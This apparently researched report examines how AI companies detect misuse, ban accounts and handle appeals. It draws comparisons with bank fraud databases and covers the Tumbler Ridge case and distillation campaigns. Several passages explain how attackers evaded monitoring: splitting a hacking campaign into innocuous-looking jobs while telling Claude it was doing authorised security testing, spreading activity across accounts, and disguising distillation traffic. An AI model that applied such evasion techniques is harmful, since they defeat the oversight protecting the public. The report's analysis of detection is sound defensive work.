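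Supporters of wide sharing can cite Cifas's own estimate that its services helped businesses prevent more than £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025, though it isn't clear how much of that depends on shared entries. The database's safeguards, such as a standard of proof, accurate data and separate records for victims, mostly apply before or during filing. Members must also interpret an entry in proportion to the product, so the same entry might justify refusing someone a large loan but only monitoring a basic account more closely.

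People who worry more about errors want stronger protection after a person is listed, including prompt notice, specific reasons and a review by someone other than the firm that made the entry. British data protection law provides one basis for such protection. According to Chambers' *Blacklisted* (2022), the operator of a fraud database will probably have to show that its interest in preventing fraud outweighs the listed person's rights and interests.

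The two sets of safeguards are compatible, and the figures in the table are a reason to use both. A standard of proof reduces wrong entries but can't eliminate them, and a person who has lost every account needs a quick correction more than someone who has lost only one. It would also help to keep records of suspected fraud separate from records of unpaid bills and insolvency, as Cifas largely does and the American agencies do not.

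### What a banned AI user can ask for

When AI companies warn each other about a user, a network address or payment card identifies that person less reliably than a verified name does. If one company bans a student for writing malware and passes on the address of the university network, another company may become suspicious of everyone on that network. At a minimum, it would be sensible for AI companies to adopt MATCH's rule that an acquirer must confirm a match before relying on it.

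A person banned from an AI service has less recourse than a bank customer. They can appeal to the company, but the Financial Ombudsman Service covers only regulated financial firms, and the new British notice rules cover only payment services. In the United States, it is doubtful whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act would apply to warnings that AI companies exchange.

Data protection law in Britain and the European Union applies to AI companies, so users there can ask for the personal data a company holds about them and have errors corrected. The law also gives them some protection against fully automated decisions with serious consequences. Losing a chatbot account may not be serious enough to qualify, though it might be for someone whose business depends on the service.

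AI companies also have reasons to withhold details, since a full explanation of a ban could teach a malicious user how to avoid the next one. They could still follow the American screening rules and tell a banned user when another company's warning contributed to the decision and which company sent it. Otherwise, the user would not know where to ask for a correction.

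## Account bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

British banks ended about 453,000 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024/25. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, although outsiders can't tell how many belonged to real people. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe how they get from a suspicious request to a ban. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses.

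### From a flagged request to a ban

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. The company instructs or specially trains them to recognise particular kinds of violation, and can run several on the same conversation at once, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It also compares the hashes of uploaded images with those of known child sexual abuse material.

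A classifier can block an answer without putting the account at risk of a ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Security researchers and biologists, whose legitimate work can look like misuse, can apply for programmes that relax some blocks.

If Anthropic thinks a user is breaking the rules, it can warn the user, limit or suspend the account, or close it. According to an Anthropic support page, warnings to a business that uses the API depend on how much violating activity comes from its whole account. Counting by account makes sense for a business with 50,000 customers, since a few of them will always ask for something forbidden. But if someone splits the same activity evenly among five API accounts, only a fifth of it counts toward a warning on each.

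Staff confirm at least some bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) quotes a notice in which Anthropic told a user that its automated systems had found many signs of violations, which its team then reviewed. But staff can hardly look closely at every account, because the 11.4 million bans come to about 63,000 a day. Spending two minutes on each would take more than 260 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Either some bans are fully automatic, or reviewers judge many accounts at once.

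OpenAI described its process in its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes online services publish how they moderate content. An automated system keeps a history of each account's violations and warns the user that the account may be closed. If the violations continue, OpenAI may remove the user's access to one service or close the account. Human reviewers have typically checked the individual violations that lead to a closure, and a person reviews any appeal. For the worst violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, OpenAI can close the account without a series of warnings.

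OpenAI's detectors now include reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when the company bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Mastercard's list of terminated merchants is similar in that it names a merchant's owners. Both measures require the company to correctly identify who owns an account or business.

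Anthropic's rules forbid coordinating malicious activity across accounts, returning through another account after a ban, and creating several accounts to avoid detection. Like the US law on structuring, the last rule depends on the person's purpose, so someone who keeps separate accounts for work and home hasn't broken it.

Anthropic can also look for suspicious patterns without having staff read individual chats. Clio, a tool it described in December 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations with private details left out, then groups similar summaries. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts writing spam to push websites up search results. The coordination between accounts broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the network.

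### How sure a company has to be

Anthropic's policy used to say that the company could act if it learned that a user had violated the rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the policy. Under the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic can act if it suspects that a user may have violated the rules.

The new standard is lower than the one Cifas sets for its fraud database, and closer to the "reason to believe" that Mastercard requires for its list of merchants. The change may make little difference in practice. Suspending an account during an investigation almost always means acting on suspicion, and the policy also covers mild steps such as warnings. But the policy applies the same standard to a warning and a permanent ban, and a ban should require more evidence.

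### What the companies may read

The companies can investigate only what they have stored and have permission to read. OpenAI monitors activity through automated systems and human review, as its privacy policy allows.

The 30-day log that Anthropic keeps for its most capable models should be enough to reconstruct a fast campaign. But if someone spread a project over three months, only about the last third would still be in the log, unless Anthropic had flagged the earlier parts and kept them longer.

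Some customers, such as hospitals that handle patient records, have good reasons to keep a provider's staff from seeing their data. Microsoft lets some customers who use OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform opt out of human review, but warns in *Abuse monitoring* that detection may then be less accurate. Without a reviewer, an automated system has to decide whether a request for malware came from a criminal or a malware researcher.

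### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run software. It investigated for ten days and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a few.

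The attackers had built software that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might look for weaknesses in a network while another tested whether a password worked and a third sorted through data. Security companies do this work lawfully for clients who want their defences tested, and the attackers told Claude it was doing the same. According to Anthropic, each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers' software kept track of the overall plan, so a classifier that read one session would have had little evidence of an attack.

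The attack was long and fast enough to trigger detection. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. People can't type that fast, so the requests must have come from software. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary, and corrected this the next day.)

Investigators then examined the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, which did not depend on finding one plainly malicious request. They estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to go from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

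Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, without waiting for the investigation to end. It also notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts early limits the damage but can tip off the attackers. The same risk leads US banks to keep suspicious activity reports secret.

The case is good evidence that investigators can reconstruct a divided attack once alerted to it, but weaker evidence that they would notice a patient attacker. Like a wave of card testing, this campaign was conspicuous because of its speed and volume, and it still got into several organisations. A group that worked at human speed from a few unrelated accounts would have been much harder to find. Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts the group used, how long it had been active or which details connected the sessions. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it was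 improving its classifiers for cyberattacks and still developing ways to investigate large distributed attacks.

OpenAI's investigators also deal with organised groups. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers an OpenAI report on banning accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Some users posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials. They combined ChatGPT with other tools, such as social media accounts, so OpenAI's logs would have recorded only part of their activity.

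### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic (2026) reports the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals for each half-year. The table combines its latest figures with those it published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
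| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled.

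Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Its detectors may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its staff may have become more willing to reverse a decision. A single faulty detector could also have produced a large batch of mistaken bans that staff later reversed.

The share of bans that users appealed hardly changed with the extra ten million bans. If most of those bans had been of fake accounts that software had opened in bulk, the share would probably have fallen, because few people would bother to defend such accounts. This suggests that the mix of real and fake accounts also stayed about the same, but the evidence is weak because people who run fake accounts can automate their appeals too.

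### Why the figures don't show how many bans were wrong

The low success rate of appeals could mean that the bans were accurate, since a company that banned only guilty people would reject every appeal. Some commentators have instead read it as proof of injustice. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, concludes that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one guilty one.

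The total also combines bans made for different reasons, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. It can close an account for misuse, for breaking its commercial or consumer terms, or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. A student who opens an account from an unsupported country may have broken the rules without being malicious. The reports from 2025 mention only violations of the Usage Policy, so their figures may cover fewer kinds of ban than later ones.

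Most banned users never appeal, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Someone who has lost months of work has more reason to appeal than someone who used Claude twice. Some innocent users may not appeal because they expect to lose or do not know that they can.

Fake accounts complicate the calculation further, because banning them harms no honest owner. Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fake, that real people owned the other 1.4 million and made all the appeals, and that staff decided every appeal correctly. The published figures would still be consistent with both of the following error rates. If everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 people, or 3% of the real owners. If those who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, it wrongly banned about 148,000, or 10.6%.

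Even the correct number would show only the precision of Anthropic's bans. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of innocent people who use Claude, which the ban figures don't include.

A company could get a much better estimate by having different staff review a random sample of its bans, much as the US tax inspector general did with structuring forfeitures. If Anthropic did this for each reason for banning, outsiders could at least distinguish mistakes about harmful use from disputes about where someone lives.

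### What the EU reports add

The EU's reporting forms contain some of the detail that Anthropic's totals lack. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they break down moderation decisions by type of illegal content or rule violation, detection method and restriction imposed. Anthropic has completed the forms for May to December 2025.

However, these forms can't explain the 11.4 million bans, because they cover an earlier period and only the parts of the Claude.ai website and app that fall under the law. Anthropic also notes that the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai, since regulators designed it mainly for platforms where people publish things to each other.

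OpenAI publishes no comparable worldwide totals for bans and appeals. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports and several hundred government requests for user data, but not how many accounts the company closed. Adding up the suspensions in OpenAI's EU figures would not give the number of people who lost their accounts either, because OpenAI classifies a warning as a suspension of the service. It also counts both actions if it takes two over one piece of content.

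According to the European Commission, online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect. That is almost three times the share of appeals that succeeded at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but it covers deleted and hidden posts as well as closed accounts. A platform can often restore a deleted post at little risk, whereas an AI company that restores the wrong account may let a criminal back in.

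### Bans that users couldn't explain

Complaints about bans are often that no specific reason was given. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, cutting employees off from their conversations and the tools they had connected to Claude. The notice mentioned a usage policy violation but didn't identify it, and the only way to appeal was an online form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo regained access after 15 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation* reports that the suspension was later judged a false positive. It isn't clear whether the form or the public outcry led to the reversal.

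Treating an organisation as one user prevents a group from spreading misuse across its members' accounts. At Belo, it also meant that one mistake stopped the work of 60 people. According to its support page, Anthropic distinguishes between a ban on a person and a hold on an organisation, and a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review of the hold.

OpenAI had a similar failure on 5 June 2026. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, records that a fault caused OpenAI to suspend some accounts incorrectly. OpenAI marked the problem as resolved in under three hours, but found more affected users that evening. It finished restoring the accounts the next morning.

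A user called Madbaron (2026) complained on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, that they had been caught up in a mass ban, appealed at once and lost. Support then refused to reopen the case, although OpenAI was restoring other people's accounts. An OpenAI employee replied that Madbaron was banned a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the ban manually. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the ban, but OpenAI confirmed that support could not reverse or re-examine a final appeal decision. That is a bad rule for a company that sometimes finds many mistaken bans at once, because it can leave people who appealed immediately worse off than those who waited.

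In October 2026, Claude users with Russian passports reported losing their accounts immediately after an identity check. One lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Meduza found nothing about nationality in Anthropic's list of supported regions. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports only Anthropic's general position that it verifies identities for security and compliance. The company didn't comment on the complaints, so it is unclear whether the passports caused the bans.

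A larger wave of complaints, about ChatGPT, followed in November. Some users said they had received no warning and had lost access to years of notes or work. OpenAI didn't announce the bans or disclose how many there had been, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report from a Chinese business news site. OpenAI's support account replied on a public forum that it couldn't discuss individual cases there, and directed users to the appeal process.

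Observers suggested several causes for the bans, including a crackdown on people who resell access. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese technology publication, notes that OpenAI had begun limiting the number of paid accounts per device and payment card a few days earlier, but presents a link to the bans as speculation. It also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse". After 11 days, the company apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited the kind of software analysis the researcher was doing.

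In one of the November complaints, a subscriber who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro said OpenAI had closed the account because of a suspected link to another account it had closed earlier. The subscriber denied ever having used a second account and said OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour, according to *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

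If the subscriber was telling the truth, they had little to put in the appeal. OpenAI could name the kind of link, such as a shared payment card, without revealing anything about the other account's owner. An honest user could then explain that the card belongs to a relative, but a malicious user would learn what to change.

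## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI may have linked the Pro subscriber to a stranger's account by mistake, but it failed to link two accounts that belonged to the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The attacker, an 18-year-old in the small British Columbia town, killed eight people there on 10 February 2026, including six children, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account eight months earlier without telling the police.

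| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI detects conversations about gun violence, bans the account and decides not to tell the police |
| After the ban | The same person uses a second account |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack |
| Later in February | OpenAI finds the second account and gives it to the police |
| April | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologises to the town; the first seven lawsuits begin |
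| 2 September | Students, teachers and a principal file 30 more lawsuits |
| 21 September | The province of British Columbia sues |
| 3 December | A judge orders the release of most of the conversations on 8 December |

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI's fullest account of its decision is a letter dated 26 February 2026 from O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but, according to O'Leary, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral to the police.

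*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a lawsuit that gives the reason for the flag as "gun violence activity and planning". This may only be the name of a broad category of violations, so it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had found a plan.

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims and their families, summarises the newspaper's findings in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

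### How the second account went unnoticed

OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, including a ban for violence, but it missed the attacker. O'Leary writes that the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

OpenAI hasn't explained why its system failed or said when the user opened the account. It is also unclear whether the two accounts shared an email address, device or payment card. Since the name helped OpenAI find the second account, the company probably held information that could identify its owner. It may have had no reason to search for that person until the attack.

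Mark Follman, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones, reviewed large parts of both accounts' history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports his finding that the user told ChatGPT on the second account about the ban on the first, and kept using the second account until the day of the attack. The mention of the ban was a clue that the accounts were linked. The clue would have been weak alone, because many people who mention an earlier ban are innocent, but combined with violent content it was a good reason for a person to review the account.

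Follman also asked whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account, but as of late September OpenAI had not answered. If the systems did flag it, reviewers who didn't know about the first account would have treated the user as a first-time offender. If they didn't, a link to the first account could have justified closer monitoring, because someone already banned over gun violence is more likely than the average user to be dangerous.

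The first account crossed the threshold for a ban, so this was not quite distributed misuse. But the user could start again with a clean record, so the ban had a similar effect to splitting activity between accounts. One person's two accounts at one company should also have been easier to link than the accounts of an organised campaign. OpenAI's failure to link them is a reason to doubt that it could reliably link accounts run by a skilled group, although one case can't show how often its system succeeds.

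### One threshold for a ban, another for the police

OpenAI bans users for breaking its rules, but it required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before telling the police, according to Edelson. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that under OpenAI's 2025 policy, ChatGPT directed suicidal users to professional help and the company did not contact the police about them.

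It makes sense to set a higher threshold for reporting users to the police than for banning them. A mistaken ban inconveniences an innocent person, but a mistaken report that someone is planning a shooting may bring armed officers to their home. However, this means that OpenAI bans some users it considers dangerous without reporting them, because they fall below the threshold for a report. Once it bans them, it can no longer see what they are doing unless it recognises them when they come back.

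The word "imminent" also makes the standard hard to meet. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent, even if the user was already dangerous.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. An OpenAI statement from April still refers to an "imminent and credible risk", so the company seems to have changed the evidence it requires more than the standard.

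According to the letter, OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so this work must have started before the attack, which happened only 16 days before the letter. O'Leary doesn't give the date of the new criteria or mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. If the criteria were in place before February, reviewing the most serious bans for violence again might have led OpenAI to warn the police in time.

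O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that automated systems use to detect violence.

### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI admits that it banned the account, considered telling the police and decided not to. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" about that decision (Fortune, 2026). A South Korean lawyer, 정 (2026), writes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that an apology is not an admission of legal liability. But OpenAI can't avoid liability just by showing that it followed its own threshold, since a court may find that the threshold was too high.

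The plaintiffs argue mainly that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police, and that ChatGPT, especially the model GPT-4o, was a defective product that encouraged violent thinking. In one of the suits filed in April, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation", according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

The suits filed on 2 September add a disputed claim about OpenAI's leaders. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman approved it. The phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim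 but don't know it first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played any part. His account contradicts the claim about Lehane, but doesn't settle whether investigators recommended a referral and someone else refused. The Wall Street Journal's reporting supports the claim that staff disagreed. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province's lawsuit repeats that claim, but relies partly on the same reporting, along with whistleblowers.

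### The courts and the Canadian government

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay the province's recovery costs, and is asking for a court order that would change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Premier David Eby had earlier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

In September, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits by victims and families. Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In British Columbia, OpenAI is challenging the privacy commissioner's order to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

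OpenAI also tried to keep the attacker's conversations secret. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, except for those about weapons and explosives. Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable.

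According to The Logic, Canada's federal government threatened in February to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge the government to bring consumer chatbots under a revised act immediately. O'Leary's promises are voluntary, and OpenAI could change its criteria again.

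### How a bank's duty differs

A US bank has much less discretion over whether to report. Its duty to file a suspicious activity report depends on suspicion, whether or not harm is imminent. The bank can file the report and keep the account open, whereas OpenAI closed the account and told no one outside the company.

The bank's report goes to FinCEN, where investigators can search for it later. It may be too weak to justify any action until another bank reports the same person. A similar office for threats of violence could connect a warning from an AI company with one from a school or a second AI company. AI companies could then report users to that office at a lower threshold than they would need for calling the local police. But it would also give the government a database of people's most disturbing conversations, most of which would never lead to violence.

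A law could also protect companies that report in good faith, as US law protects banks from lawsuits over their suspicious activity reports. 정 describes the problem in South Korea, where private platforms have no general legal duty to report plans for violent crime. A company may face a privacy complaint if it reports a user and a negligence claim if it doesn't. 정 also points out that a company that screens conversations may end up with more legal responsibility than one that doesn't. Banks can't avoid responsibility this way, because the law requires them to monitor transactions.

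### Whether AI companies should have to report

The strongest reason for a legal duty is that, without one, the company sets its own threshold and judges its own compliance. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who make money from them.

The possible harm is also so large that a referral can be worthwhile even when the user is very probably innocent. Suppose missing an attacker is a thousand times worse than making a needless referral. The company should then tell the police when the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1%, under the same cost rule that card issuers can use to decline payments.

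However, a duty with heavy fines could produce the flood of reports that Takáts predicted for banks. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 plan an attack in a given year. If the company reports 40 of them and 1 in 100,000 of its other users, the police receive reports on about 5,000 innocent people. Only 0.8% of the reports are about attackers, but that is still well above 0.1%, so the reports are worthwhile on average. If fear of fines leads the company to report 1 in 1,000 innocent users, the police receive about 500,000 needless reports. The share about attackers falls to 0.008%, and the police would struggle to find the attackers.

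These figures don't include the effect on people who are never reported. Users who expect the police to read about their violent thoughts may stop discussing them with a chatbot, including users whom ChatGPT might have persuaded to seek help. A duty to report could also become a duty to look for things to report, which would increase monitoring of everyone's private conversations.

A legal duty wouldn't fix poor reviews either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes the complaint in a separate lawsuit over an alleged stalker. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and a human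 reviewer reversed the decision the next day, although the conversations named people he was targeting.

A narrow duty to report threats seems better than leaving the choice to companies or copying the banks' low standard of suspicion. An AI company would have to tell the authorities when trained reviewers found a credible threat to other people, even one without a date or place. Regulators could penalise a company for ignoring its reviewers' findings, but not for every attack it failed to predict, so companies would feel less pressure to report everyone. If the plaintiffs are right about what OpenAI's investigators concluded, this rule would have required OpenAI to alert the authorities in June 2025, though nobody has shown that the police could then have prevented the attack.

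정 recommends that companies decide in advance who makes these decisions and by what criteria, and keep a tamper-proof record of the reasons and approvals. With such a record, the court could check whether OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and, if so, who turned them down.

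## Distillation campaigns run through thousands of accounts

OpenAI did not notice that two ChatGPT accounts belonged to the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but Anthropic says it has connected tens of thousands of Claude accounts to a few Chinese AI companies. It accuses them of running distillation campaigns, in which a company trains its own model by querying a competitor's model in bulk, against the competitor's terms.

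### What distillation is and why companies forbid it

In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission benefits from research and computing it didn't pay for. The teacher's reasoning before it answers is especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and several of the campaigns tried to extract the full version.

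Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports company research in which distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges had little to do with either. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a particular campaign improved a student model, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* acknowledges, although it argues for sanctions.

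### Who was accused

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running distillation campaigns. On 10 June it wrote to two senior US senators with allegations against Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that White House officials heard the same allegations. In September, Anthropic named seven companies. The June figures below come from ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), and the other figures come from Anthropic.

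| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies | Not given |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | See above | Not given |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | See above | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | May to July |
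| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |

The September report also names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no totals for either. It says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records.

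On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but present no direct evidence that it directed them.

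None of the six companies answered requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September allegations, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports. In an earlier statement that didn't address Claude, DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model on web data and had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI (Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*).

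Some critics consider the complaints hypocritical. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing US AI companies for training on their work without permission. This affects how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not whether the accounts were fraudulent.

A better reason for caution is that Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and describes its evidence without publishing it. The advisory offers some support, but it isn't fully independent, since it refers to AI companies' own disclosures. It also differs from Anthropic's report on one point. The advisory says Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but the report describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up.

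### The signals that connected the accounts

Anthropic had to work out which accounts were acting together and who was behind them. It attributed to DeepSeek a group of accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. It took this pattern as a sign of load balancing, in which software divides a large job among many accounts so that the job runs faster and no account stands out.

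Repetitive prompts were another clue. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest users might ask for that, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In Alibaba's later campaign, software added the same instruction to every request.

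Anthropic compared network addresses and request metadata (technical details sent with each request) to identify the company behind each campaign. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

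Each signal has innocent explanations, and combining signals helps less than it might seem to because one explanation can account for several of them. Suppose 1% of innocent groups of accounts share a payment method, 1% send requests at the same times and 1% use nearly identical prompts. If these traits were independent, only one innocent group in a million would have all three. But a company that buys fifty accounts for its staff and runs the same script on each will have all three. Evidence from a different kind of source, such as a partner's report, therefore adds more than another sign of coordination.

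The advisory suggests looking for accounts with similar registration details, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and heavy use relative to the subscription price. Banks also look for new accounts that behave this way, such as those that pass on nearly all the money they receive.

By summer, the wording of requests had become less useful for detecting some campaigns. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek were forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training, so the requests were as varied as ordinary use. They also contained secrets, including surveillance footage and working passwords for a Russian government database. An investigation into linked accounts can therefore expose people who didn't know they were using Claude.

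Even when an account is correctly linked to a company, the provider's rules determine whether that link is a violation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). A connection to Alibaba would therefore not by itself violate OpenAI's or Google's rules.

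### How resellers hide and replace accounts

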